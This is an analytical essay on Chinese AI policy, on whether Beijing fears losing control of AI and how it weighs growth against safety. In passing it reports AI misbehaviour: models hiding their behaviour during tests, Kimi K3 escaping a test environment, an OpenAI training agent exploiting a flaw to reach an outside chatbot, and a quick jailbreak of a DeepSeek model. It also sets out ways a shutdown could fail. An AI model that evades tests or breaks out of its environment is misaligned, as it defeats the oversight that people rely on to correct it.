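
In "Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?" (29 September 2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued that the Chinese debate is between control and speed, rather than between safety and speed as outsiders tend to assume.

When officials debate safety, they ask whether a model might deceive its developers or help somebody make a weapon, and they worry more as it becomes more capable. When they debate control, they ask who runs the model, what it tells the public, and whether the company will obey an order to change it. An official concerned with control could be relaxed about a very powerful model run by a loyal company but alarmed by a weak one that discusses forbidden subjects.

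Much of China's existing regulation fits Lee's reading. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, wrote in the Financial Times in November 2026 that the government checks public chatbots mainly to see whether they comply with censorship rules. She also described how taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan against driverless cabs run by the technology company Baidu drew the leadership's attention. The threat to the Party in that case came from the drivers' anger, since the cabs were still under their operators' control.

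Le Grand Continent's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a French commentary on Chen's essay, similarly argues that the Party worries most about AI's effect on its control of the political process. It contrasts the American technology executives who were calling for a slowdown that month with their quieter Chinese counterparts.

But the quiet is poor evidence of what Chinese people think. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes it to "control, not consent". If the authorities limit what people may say about AI, those limits partly explain why there is little public alarm. Engineers and officials could be much more worried in private than in public, or equally worried.

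Lee's account fits the rules of 2023 better than the official texts of 2026. Sacks points to a report on frontier AI risks, published in September and linked to the internet regulator, that resembles a Western memo on AI safety. It covers attacks on energy, transport and health care as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it recommends evaluating systems before release. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gave one reason for the change. While Chinese models lagged behind, she wrote, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate their applications. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, decision-makers face that problem too. Lu left open whether the new tone is strategic or opportunistic.

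Chinese officials now seem to be having both debates. The one about control is older and backed by more binding rules. State media deny that either involves a real conflict. In a commentary on Xi's speech, Xinhua insisted that making AI controllable does not mean putting it in shackles.

### Pulling the plug

Some people in Beijing reportedly think a strong state has little to fear from a rogue AI. According to the Straits Times' report from Beijing, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), the likely response there would be to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and detain whoever was responsible.

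Someone who believes this can take the danger seriously and still be fairly calm. Suppose two governments agree that there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI system escaping control in the next decade. The first expects to stop such a system before it does serious harm nine times out of ten, and the second only one time in ten. The first government therefore puts the chance of disaster at 1%, and the second at 9%. Their estimates differ mostly because they disagree about their own ability to stop the system.

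A government that didn't care about rogue AI would have no reason to make sure its off switch worked. The circuit breakers that Chinese regulators have suggested and the emergency response that Xi wants are the preparations of people who expect to need a switch and to be able to use it. This confidence weakens one part of the fear claim, that leaders are troubled by loss of control, but not the other, that they believe it is a serious danger.

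The confidence has some basis. The Chinese government can order companies and network operators to act within hours, without waiting for a court, and few democracies could do the same. But there are at least four ways in which pulling the plug could fail:

- Officials have to notice the problem first. The models in the Framework that hid their behaviour during tests show how hard this could be.
- The system may be running elsewhere. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, meaning files that anyone can download and run, and a blackout in China would not affect a copy on a server in Brazil.
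- Switching off gets more expensive as people come to depend on AI. Cowhig notes that China's "AI Plus" plan would put AI into medical diagnosis, city management, public safety and disaster response. Officials might have to shut down the very tools they were using to handle the emergency.
- The threat of arrest affects only people. It may make developers more careful, but it also gives an engineer who discovers an escape a reason to keep quiet about it.

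At least some of these doubts have reached Chinese readers. In July 2026 Caixin ran an article with a headline about the "paradox" of one-click shutdown (“一键关停”悖论).

### The Party's control and everyone's control

People who think Beijing cares only about its own power often conclude that it can't be worried about rogue AI. Sacks says she frequently hears Western commentators claim that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants to protect the Communist Party. She says they use this claim to argue against new safeguards in the United States.

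The Party consists of human beings, so it can't control an AI that no human can control. Such a system should frighten leaders who are obsessed with control more than it frightens leaders who are used to sharing power with courts, companies and voters.

The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't settle what Chinese leaders feel. People tend to fear what has happened before, and popular revolts and foreign pressure have brought down ruling parties, while no AI has. Leaders who believe they could switch an AI off would also have an answer to the reply. It is more useful to ask when concern for Party control would lead officials to act against loss of control over AI.

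If a model in a Shanghai laboratory broke out of its test environment, as Kimi K3 did in Britain, a program that nobody controls would be loose on Chinese networks. The Party controls companies and citizens through licences, censorship and the threat of prison, none of which works on a program. Party officials and safety researchers would both want to find the model, isolate it and learn how it got out. The reply holds up well in this case. One weakness is that an escaped model might never say anything political, so inspectors who looked only at what models tell the public would miss it.

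A model can spread banned political content while remaining under human control. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock answers about the government's good work, and a model from Alibaba recommended some programmes but added praise for official ones. In sample questions linked to China's safety standards, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity", so the Party would have regarded a direct answer as a failure of *anquan*. But a chatbot that gave one would have done what its user asked, and its developer could have retrained it or switched it off the same day.

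AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, but the Party can lose control of AI that other people still firmly control. A crackdown on chatbots that discuss Taiwan therefore shows that the Party is anxious about its own control, but it is not evidence that Chinese leaders fear rogue AI.

Censorship might still help with safety indirectly, because a company that has to keep its chatbot off hundreds of subjects gets a lot of practice at making a model follow rules. So far the benefit appears small. The China Media Project needed about five minutes to jailbreak a DeepSeek model, meaning to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that jailbreaking some of the models it tested took up to seven hours. The comparison is rough, because the tests differed and models with open weights are especially hard to protect, but it suggests that years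 of strict content rules have not made Chinese models robust.

### Measures that serve one fear or several

These fears only partly overlap, so some measures in Chinese AI policy would help against all of them, while others address just one.

| Measure | AI escaping human control | The Party losing its hold on society | Foreign AI used against China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and early warning | Helps, if it tracks what agents do | Helps | Helps |
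| Power to shut systems down quickly | Helps, unless copies are running abroad | Helps | Helps against attacks that depend on Chinese networks |
| Tests of whether a model resists shutdown | Helps | Helps only if a model really escapes | Little effect |
| Test questions on banned political content | No effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Chinese-made chips and software | No effect, or makes it worse | Little effect | Helps |
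| Keeping sensitive data out of foreign AI products | No effect | Little effect | Helps |

Chen had foreign enemies in mind when he proposed the monitoring platform, but it would be useful against all three dangers. How useful would depend on what it monitored. A platform that scanned social media for deepfakes would miss an agent copying itself between servers, while one that recorded what agents did on a network might catch both that agent and a foreign hacker's. Chinese chips would protect the country from an American embargo, but might also let its laboratories train powerful models sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

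Some Chinese rules address none of these fears. A new regulation on companion chatbots, for example, is meant to prevent self-harm and suicide among users. Sacks reports that several companies removed their AI agents from app stores to be sure they complied with it.

Limits on open weights are the hardest measure to interpret. A published model can't be recalled, so holding back the strongest models would reduce the risk of uncontrollable copies, keep uncensored versions from circulating in China and deny the technology to foreign rivals. Media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that Beijing was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open models. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati could not tell whether the idea came from concern about alignment or about know-how leaking abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China noted there that Xi had just repeated his support for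 open-source AI, which gives China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. A rule that blocked only foreign downloads would suggest that the motive was to prevent leaks. A rule that made developers test for escape and resistance to shutdown before releasing a model to anyone, including Chinese users, would be hard to explain without some fear of the model itself.

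## What it means to rank one goal above another

Many people who doubt that Beijing would give up growth to make AI safer say that it ranks development above safety. That claim can mean four different things, and each implies a different forecast of what Chinese leaders would do.

### Four meanings of "higher"

Absolute priority means that no amount of the lower goal justifies any loss of the higher one. Economists call this a lexicographic preference because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Notes to Preferences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as always preferring the option with more of the first good and using the second good only to break ties. A government that gave development absolute priority over AI safety would refuse any safety measure that it expected to reduce growth on balance, even if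 the measure delayed one product by only a day and saved a million lives.

Giving one goal more weight is a less extreme way to rank it above another. Both goals still count, and enough of one can make up for a loss of the other. The trade-off rate is how much gain on one goal compensates for a given loss on the other (Keeney 2002, *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*). A government that puts a large weight on development will still accept effective safety measures that slow development only a little, and will refuse those that slow it a lot.

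Development can also take priority by default until somebody shows that the danger has passed a certain level. Transport researchers have modelled travellers' choices this way. *Lexicographic answering in travel choice* (Killi, Nossum and Veisten, 2007) describes a model in which safety from accidents mostly worked as a minimum standard, and travellers then weighed journey time against tolls. A government with such a default might refuse every safety measure for years and then change course abruptly after an accident.

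The last meaning is that development is a means to security, since only a developed country can be secure. The Chinese slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity expresses this belief. Because the belief is about cause and effect, even a leader who cared only about security could hold it. Such a leader would resist measures that weakened China against its rivals, but would slow AI down if he came to think faster progress made the country less safe.

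### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Chinese leaders value avoiding an AI catastrophe at 10,000 units, where a unit is some fixed amount of economic development. The figure covers deaths, disorder and lost power, but not lost growth. The leaders think the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and that several months of compulsory testing before each release would cut it to 0.5%. The expected gain from testing is

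10,000 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 50 units.

If testing sets development back by 20 units, the leaders accept the loss and come out 30 ahead. If it sets development back by 100, they refuse, because they would end up 50 behind. They are equally afraid and rank the two goals the same way in both cases. The sacrifice claim is therefore true of these leaders when the loss is 20 units and false when it is 100.

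Leaders who gave development absolute priority would refuse the testing in both cases, and even if it reduced growth by only one unit. But a catastrophe would probably also destroy a lot of development. If it destroyed 5,000 units, halving the risk would save an expected 25 units of growth, so even these leaders would accept testing that reduced growth by 20 units, because they would expect more growth overall.

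Now suppose the leaders who weigh both goals come to believe that testing would cut the risk from 1% to zero. The gain doubles to 100 units. They would now accept testing if it meant giving up 99 units, and would be indifferent at 100. They have become more confident that testing works, but they still think a catastrophe would be just as bad, and just as likely without testing.

To add the other two meanings, suppose that leaders with a default act only if they think the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. Suppose also that leaders who see development as a means to security think each lost unit of growth exposes China to two units of harm from foreign rivals. By their reckoning, testing that reduces growth by 20 units also brings 40 units of harm from rivals, and the total loss of 60 is more than the 50 units gained from testing.

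| What "development ranks higher" means | Testing costs 20 | Testing costs 100 | What could change a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Refuse | Refuse | Testing that costs no growth on balance |
| Larger weight | Accept | Refuse | A lower price, or testing that works better |
| Default until danger is shown | Refuse | Refuse | Evidence that the chance of catastrophe is above 2% |
| Means to security | Refuse | Refuse | Evidence that slower growth would not expose China to rivals |

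Three of the four kinds of leader refuse both trades, so an outsider who saw only the refusals could not tell them apart. The outsider would need to know which kind he was dealing with to have any chance of changing a leader's mind. A frightening new experiment might persuade leaders with a default but would not sway leaders with an absolute priority.

### Importance and price

Leaders sometimes say which of two goals matters more, but such statements don't specify how much of one the leaders would give up for the other. British government guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), explains why with the example of a family buying a car. The family may consider safety extremely important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one they buy. Similarly, a Chinese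 official could sincerely believe that preventing an AI catastrophe matters more than anything else, and still choose the policy that is better for growth when he thinks two policies are equally risky.

People are bad at making this adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviewed experiments that measured it on a scale from 0, for people who ignore how much the options differ, to 1, for people who take full account of it. Two of the studies found an average of 0.34. The scores depended heavily on how people were asked. In the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), people asked directly about each feature's importance scored only 0.12, according to Monat, while people who had to trade one feature against another scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

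These were individuals making small decisions, not political leadership bodies. Still, their choices suggest that a general statement about what matters most is a poor guide to what someone will give up, and that a decision in which they had to sacrifice one goal for another is a better guide.

### What a refusal reveals

Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable mental states. The main objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam loves wasabi would be wrong about what she will eat next. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that the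 notion is so unclear that economists should abandon it.

The same problem arises when leaders refuse a safety measure. If they won't give up 100 units for testing, an outsider learns only that they expect to gain less than 100 from it. If they think testing would cut the risk of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, they must value avoiding one at less than 20,000 units, but if they think it would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, they could value it at almost 100,000. The refusal alone therefore doesn't show whether they have little fear of a catastrophe or doubt that testing would do much to prevent one.

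Whether a government refuses a measure thus depends on what it would have to give up and how well it expects the measure to work, as well as on how it ranks its goals. Doubts about effectiveness are reasonable for AI, because models can hide their behaviour during tests and Chinese measures would do little about a system that escaped abroad.

Effectiveness matters just as much in more realistic calculations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derived a formula for the share of income that a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, relative to the share it consumes. The answer is the product of three numbers:

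effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

As a cautious first estimate, Jones assumes that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. That gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. If spending were half as effective, the answer would halve, even though people would value their lives just as much. In Jones's fuller model, the best share is 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 1%, and 8.3% at a risk of 0.5%. But if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. So a government that spent nothing might care about survival as much as one that spent 8% of GDP.

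Jones asks how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether to build it at all. They imagine a benevolent planner who could raise economic growth to 30% a year by allowing very powerful AI. In one scenario, the AI carries a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and a further risk that people will be unable to correct it, which leads to disaster 50 years later. The planner should go ahead only if this second risk is below 1.2%. With the same values, the planner would therefore allow the AI if the risk were 1% but refuse if it were 2%.

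In a separate calculation, which assumes that nobody can halt AI, Growiec and Prettner find that that planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction risks of about 1%. A planner can therefore build at full speed and still be willing to spend heavily on safety in other ways. Neither model uses Chinese data, and both depend on guesses about how large the risk is, so we can't use them to work out how much Beijing should spend. They do show that an outsider can conclude little about a government's values just from the fact that it is building AI.

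### When one goal always wins

A long series of refusals seems like better evidence of absolute priority than a single one. Killi and colleagues studied a similar pattern in three surveys of Norwegian travellers, with more than 2,200 respondents in total. Each person made a series of choices between two trips that differed in cost, travel time and other features. Some people always picked the trip that was better on one feature, such as travel time, regardless of how the trips compared on the others.

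There are three possible explanations. These people might really have given speed absolute priority. They might have been willing to trade it away, but only for a larger improvement than the survey offered, because the features usually varied by no more than 25% from the person's normal trip. Or they might have been simplifying a tedious task by looking at only one feature.

Killi and colleagues concluded that the narrow range of offers was the main reason, although they could not rule out that people were simplifying their choices. People with higher incomes and longer journeys were more likely to always choose the faster trip, as one would expect if they valued their time highly. Most of those who always chose by one feature also said the difference between its best and worst values was very important to them.

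All three explanations could apply to Beijing. If foreigners only ever propose measures that would set China back 100 units or more, leaders who would gladly accept a loss of 40 will refuse every time and seem to give development absolute priority. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and continued chip limits would have required a large sacrifice from Beijing, so the foreign ministry's hostile response is weak evidence of how China would react to a less demanding measure. Simplification is also plausible, because an official with hundreds of decisions to make may find it easier to follow a slogan than to weigh growth against safety each time.

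### Whether a state has preferences

The discussion so far has treated China's leaders as one person with one set of values. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) considered this shorthand useful for many purposes but thought it hid much of how governments make policy. He compared three explanations of the American decision to blockade Cuba in 1962. One treated the government as a single rational actor, another stressed the routines of large organisations, and the third stressed bargaining between officials. In his view, policy comes from many organisations and political players.

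Bargaining can produce a set of choices that no sensible person would make. In another invented example, three Chinese agencies are arguing about a powerful new model. The industry ministry's first choice is to release it now, its second is to release it after tests, and its last is to hold it back. The security ministry would rather release it after tests than hold it back, and would rather hold it back than release it now. The internet regulator most wants to hold it back, but would rather see it released now than let another agency run the tests.

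Two of the three agencies prefer immediate release to tests, two prefer tests to holding back, and two prefer holding back to immediate release. The government as a whole therefore has no consistent ranking, even though each agency does. Whatever the government decides, a majority of the agencies would prefer a different option, and the outcome may depend on which options they discuss first.

Xi Jinping can settle such disputes, so China may be closer to having a single decision-maker than many other governments are. But he can't settle all of them, and several parts of the Chinese state have competed to lead AI governance.

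Even one leader may not have a fixed trade-off rate. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), thought that people assign weights to their reasons as they decide, rather than discovering weights that already exist. Xi may not know how much growth he would give up for a safer AI industry until an accident or a treaty forces him to choose. The balance between control and growth in Chinese AI policy has also shifted several times since 2017.

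This objection rules out treating "China's preference" as a precise number that somebody in Beijing has in mind, but it allows a more modest idea of a ranking. Philosophers who think of preferences as states of mind deny that institutions have them, but they accept that an institution's behaviour can show a pattern of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Don Ross holds that it makes sense to attribute preferences wherever doing so helps to explain and predict behaviour. On this view, "China ranks development above AI safety" means that when the two conflict, Chinese policy regularly favours development. That can be true even if no Chinese leader has ever compared the two goals in general and ministries fight over every case.

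An observer can find such a pattern only in cases where the goals conflicted. A subsidy for safety research that also helps Chinese companies sell their models abroad serves both goals, so it doesn't show which one officials would give up. The most useful evidence is the largest sacrifice officials have accepted and the smallest they have refused for measures they thought equally effective. In the invented example these are 20 and 100, so an observer could conclude that the leaders' limit for that kind of measure lies between the two.

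The pattern may also change. If officials refused to pay 60 units for testing one year and agreed to pay 80 the next, they might have begun to care more about safety, or a different ministry might have won the argument. A change in how effective they thought testing was would also be enough to explain the shift. Leaders who still valued avoiding a catastrophe at 10,000 units would pay 80 once they thought that testing cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.5.

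## What slogans and AI policy show about the ranking

"Not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全) is the bluntest Chinese phrase about growth and *anquan*, but the people known to have applied it to AI are scholars. China's leaders prefer more balanced phrases that don't rank the two, so their policy choices are better evidence of which they put first.

### Who uses the slogan

The scholar Zhang Linghan used the phrase as the title of an analysis while regulators were relaxing their AI rules. Singer and Sheehan, who cite it, say the expression is common in Party circles. In October 2026 the news outlet Caixin put almost the same words in the headline of an interview with the scientist Gong Ke, *对话龚克* (2026). Caixin's summary of his view is milder than the headline. Gong thinks people can't demand absolute safety and stand still, so governments should adapt their rules quickly,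 and engineers should build ethical principles into their designs and monitor models throughout their life cycles. He was rejecting absolute priority for safety, which is different from giving absolute priority to development. Caixin even wrote in the first half of the headline that AI development must go together with safety.

Xi Jinping said something similar about a different subject, Asian security, at a 2014 summit in Shanghai. For most Asian countries, he said, "development means the greatest security", according to Xinhua's *Asia needs sustainable, durable security* (2014). The Jamestown Foundation's *Development is the key to peace*, an American analysis of the speech, argued that Xi was treating territorial disputes as secondary to trade. Xi also called development the foundation of security and security the precondition for development in that speech, which ranks neither above the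 other.

The economist Zhang Ming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has applied Xi's version to China's economy. Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns* reports his view that China must not sacrifice development for security. This is a clear ranking, but Zhang was not talking about AI either. His warning also suggests that officials sometimes do sacrifice growth for security, since he would otherwise have had little reason to give it.

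The slogan best fits the idea that development is a means to security. Taken literally, it rules out standing still but not slowing down, because an industry that grows by 20% a year instead of 30% is still developing. Its appeal also depends on *anquan* having two meanings. A scientist who worries about the *anquan* of a powerful model means safety, while an official who answers that not developing is the greatest threat to *anquan* means national strength. Because both use the same word, the official seems to have answered the scientist, even though a stronger economy does not by itself make the model easier to switch off.

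### The leaders' phrases

At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, arguing that a driver who isn't sure the brakes work can't press the accelerator with confidence. This can mean that safety comes first, because nobody should accelerate until the brakes work. That reading would justify holding back a model that nobody knew how to stop. The comparison can also mean that safety is a means to development, because the point of good brakes is to let the driver go faster, which would justify paying for safety research only as long as it helped China move faster overall.

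Chen Gang, the Party secretary of the Guangxi region, used the same image in September 2026, when he told ministers from China and Southeast Asia that governments must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The ministers agreed that the risks were no reason to give up developing AI, according to the news site ifeng (2026). Most people who want a slowdown don't want to give up AI either, so this agreement is weak evidence of whether these governments would accept a six-month delay. Chen also had a local interest in growth, because Guangxi hopes to adapt technology developed in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou for customers in Southeast Asia.

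The *People's Daily* article *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) quotes Xi as saying in July 2026 that China gives "equal weight to development and security" (发展和安全并重). The phrase was already in the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules on generative AI. It sets no rate for trading one goal against the other, so an official can't use it to decide how many months of delay to accept for a given fall in the chance of disaster.

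"Coordinating development and security" has the most authority of these formulas because the leadership has approved it collectively. According to Jie Dalei's *理论视野下的安全与发展*, the Party's leaders made it part of the guiding thinking for the next five-year plan in October 2020 and gave it its own section. Chen's *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026) reports that a later plenum also made it a principle for the 2026–2030 plan. In the simplest relationship that Jie describes, development and security strengthen each other. But he also calls managing the two a great challenge, which suggests that they sometimes conflict.

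The titles of Chen's essay and a June 2026 *People's Daily* article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, both describe security as an escort (护航) for development. An escort ship protects a convoy so that it can reach port, so the image supports the idea that security is a means to development, which is the reverse of the slogan.

Other writers call safety a "bottom line" (底线), or minimum standard. In September 2026, Caixin's weekly magazine ran a headline urging people to hold to AI's safety bottom line rather than call for a slowdown. Such a standard could be very demanding, because officials would have to hold back any model that failed it, however much the model might help the economy. They could favour growth only among the models that passed. But how strict the standard is depends on where they set it. A rule that developers must prove they can shut a model down would be much stricter than a rule against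 releasing models that have already caused a disaster.

The formula that shows the most about the ranking appeared in a Xinhua commentary on Xi's July speech, which argued that the faster AI advances, the more promptly China must improve its measures against loss of control. The *People's Daily* printed almost the same sentence on 7 September, and the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated it on 15 September. In this formula, the speed of AI is a given and safety measures must keep up with it. None of the three versions includes a call for developers to wait if the measures fall behind.

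### Having both

Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists most worried about extinction, has come close to asking for safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts his conversation with a *People's Daily* commentator under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with an editor's note that he would explain why safety should be the top priority. For superintelligence, his position amounts to at least a default in favour of safety until someone shows the danger is low. China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own.

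In November 2026 Zeng seemed to deny that any sacrifice was necessary. He told Guangming Online's *乌镇声音* (2026) that with safety people can have both the fish and the bear's paw, the two delicacies the philosopher Mencius used as an example of good things one sometimes has to choose between. Zeng therefore rejected the idea of "balancing" development and safety, and said that the two should advance together. He cited research, including his own team's, which he said had proved that developers can make a model very safe without any real loss in its ability to solve problems. He wanted governments to provide safety as a public service by warning companies about hidden dangers and helping to fix them, and he called for countries to tell each other about serious incidents.

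The two interviews are compatible if Zeng thinks that today's models can be both safe and useful but that superintelligence calls for patience. His research also addresses only whether making a model safer makes it less capable. Even if it doesn't, a company would lose time if it had to test the model for six months before release. It would lose much more if the model failed the tests and nobody knew how to fix the problem.

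State media have another reason to think that China can have both. The *People's Daily* article from September argues that AI has no consciousness, so whether it creates value or risk depends on who uses it, how and for what purpose. Officials could address that risk by policing bad users while the technology advances at full speed. But the same article also warns that AI could become a wild horse that no longer obeys its rider, and policing users would not prevent that.

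Only scholars clearly rank one goal above the other, and they disagree. The leaders' formulas could justify almost any decision, which is probably part of their appeal. For example, an official can use "equal weight" to defend a crackdown one year and looser rules the next.

### Five policies

For each of the five policies in the table, it helps to ask what officials were worried about, whether the policy binds developers, and how much it burdens them.

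| Policy | Officials' main worry | Does it bind developers? | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Falling behind other countries | No | None; it brought them money |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Political content | Yes, if they serve the Chinese public | Security assessments and registration |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Slow growth and slow adoption | No; its targets are for officials | Little; it brings them customers |
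| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Agents that misbehave or that attackers exploit | Not in the way a law does | Work on ways to interrupt agents and recover |
| Promise of faster AI legislation, November 2026 | Safety in general | Not yet | None yet |

#### The 2017 plan

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan put technical progress first. China was to catch up with the most advanced countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. The planners asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, but gave the state until 2025 to develop the ability to assess and control AI's risks.

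Singer and Sheehan call the years after 2017 a "Go-Go Era" of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38%. Provinces and cities competed for companies by offering research parks and subsidies. By September 2026, the *People's Daily* put the core of China's "intelligent economy" at more than 1 trillion yuan, the size planners had hoped the core AI industry would reach by 2030.

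The plan shows that Beijing cared greatly about development, but it is weak evidence of how leaders ranked development against loss of control. According to Singer and Sheehan, leaders in 2017 mainly thought of AI as a set of tools for jobs such as surveillance, speech recognition and factory automation. Such tools may be oppressive, but they don't escape human control by copying themselves to other servers. If leaders had never seriously considered that danger, they could not have decided that growth mattered more.

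#### How regulators softened the 2023 rules

The generative AI rules are a better test, because officials had to choose between two versions. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan consider this standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed softer wording. Companies lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month earlier.

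The regulators published the final rules in July, only three months after the draft. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called them much more supportive than expected. The regulators had made at least three important concessions:

- They narrowed the scope. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, as a comparison by the law firm Han Kun shows. The final rules exclude companies and researchers who don't offer a service to that public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, another analysis from Han Kun, found that this greatly reduced the burden on developers while they were still building a model.
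- They removed the draft's fines and its power to end a company's generative AI service, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators now start by telling a company to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious.
- They shared authority with the economic planners. The National Development and Reform Commission signed second, directly after the Cyberspace Administration and ahead of five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan note that the order of signatures is a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

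The rules remained burdensome for companies that served the public. Xie and Zhao (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. They also describe how a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July because the developers lacked the required Chinese licences. At the end of August, the first approved group of only eight companies and institutions, including Baidu and ByteDance, opened their models to the public, according to Asian Legal Business. Approvals then came faster, with developers registering 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

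Officials made the concessions when the economy was weak, with more than a fifth of young Chinese jobseekers out of work in June 2023. ChatGPT had also shown that China was behind in AI, and the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the leadership wanted to close the gap even if it had to give up some control. But development did not have absolute priority, because companies still had to keep forbidden political content out of their chatbots. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* judged that the final version was still meant primarily to assert control. Officials are best described as giving growth a lot of weight and accepting somewhat looser political control in return.

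Even that conclusion needs some caution, because regulators may also have changed their minds about how dangerous chatbots are. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, while a social media post can reach millions. A regulator who came to see chatbots as less threatening would relax the rules without caring any less about censorship.

The concession on research matters most for loss of control, although the lawyers who welcomed it were thinking about paperwork. A model can escape human control before any customer has used it. *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (Hu Dingkun, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes such a case at OpenAI. An agent in training had to find the author of a blog post. When its search tool failed and it couldn't reach ordinary search engines, it found a flaw in its closed training environment and connected to an outside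 chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 12 minutes, human reviewers stepped in 3 minutes later, and the company ended the training run after two and a half hours.

If the same thing happened at a Chinese laboratory that had not yet released the model, the 2023 rules wouldn't apply, though other laws might, for instance if the agent broke into somebody's computer. The regulators left out the stage at which a new model first becomes capable of escaping, which makes sense for a rule about what the public reads but would be strange in one aimed at loss of control. In 2023 officials gave up some political control in exchange for growth, and the risk of losing control of AI hardly figured in that decision.

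#### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council set targets for "AI Plus", its plan to spread AI through the economy. It wants more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Safety comes last in the plan's list of eight supporting capabilities, after such things as models, data and computing power. The order is weak evidence of safety's priority, since Chinese planners often put safeguards at the end of a document. But the targets put pressure on officials to spread AI, and the number of users and devices is easier to measure than a reduction in the risk of an AI escaping.

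Local governments were already competing to show results. Liaoning province wanted an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The *People's Daily* reported that by September 2026, more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI and over 600 million people used generative AI. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer treats the campaign as a huge experiment that other governments can learn from. He thinks China might be the first country to face the effects on jobs.

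AI Plus is strong evidence that Beijing wants growth from AI, but weaker evidence that it would refuse limits on the most capable models. A hospital or factory can meet an adoption target with last year's model, so China could in principle spread existing AI as fast as possible and still agree to delay systems that nobody yet knows how to control. The two aims would conflict more directly over agents. The State Council wants nearly everyone to use them, but regulators have described agents breaking out of tests. A ministry that had to reach 90% adoption would have a reason to oppose any rule that took popular agents offline for months.

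According to Singer and Sheehan, some Chinese scholars argue that the campaign's "addition" of AI must come with the "subtraction" of unsafe practices and unsupervised experiments. This is a call for safer adoption, which officials could follow without lowering their targets.

#### The agent guidelines

Of the five policies, only the May 2026 guidelines explicitly cover loss of control by agents, including how developers should interrupt them. Regulators still wanted both orderly use and innovation, as the Chinese title (智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见) shows. In its survey of Chinese AI governance, the *People's Daily* lists the guidelines separately from laws and ministerial rules, and praises them for giving industry a predictable policy environment.

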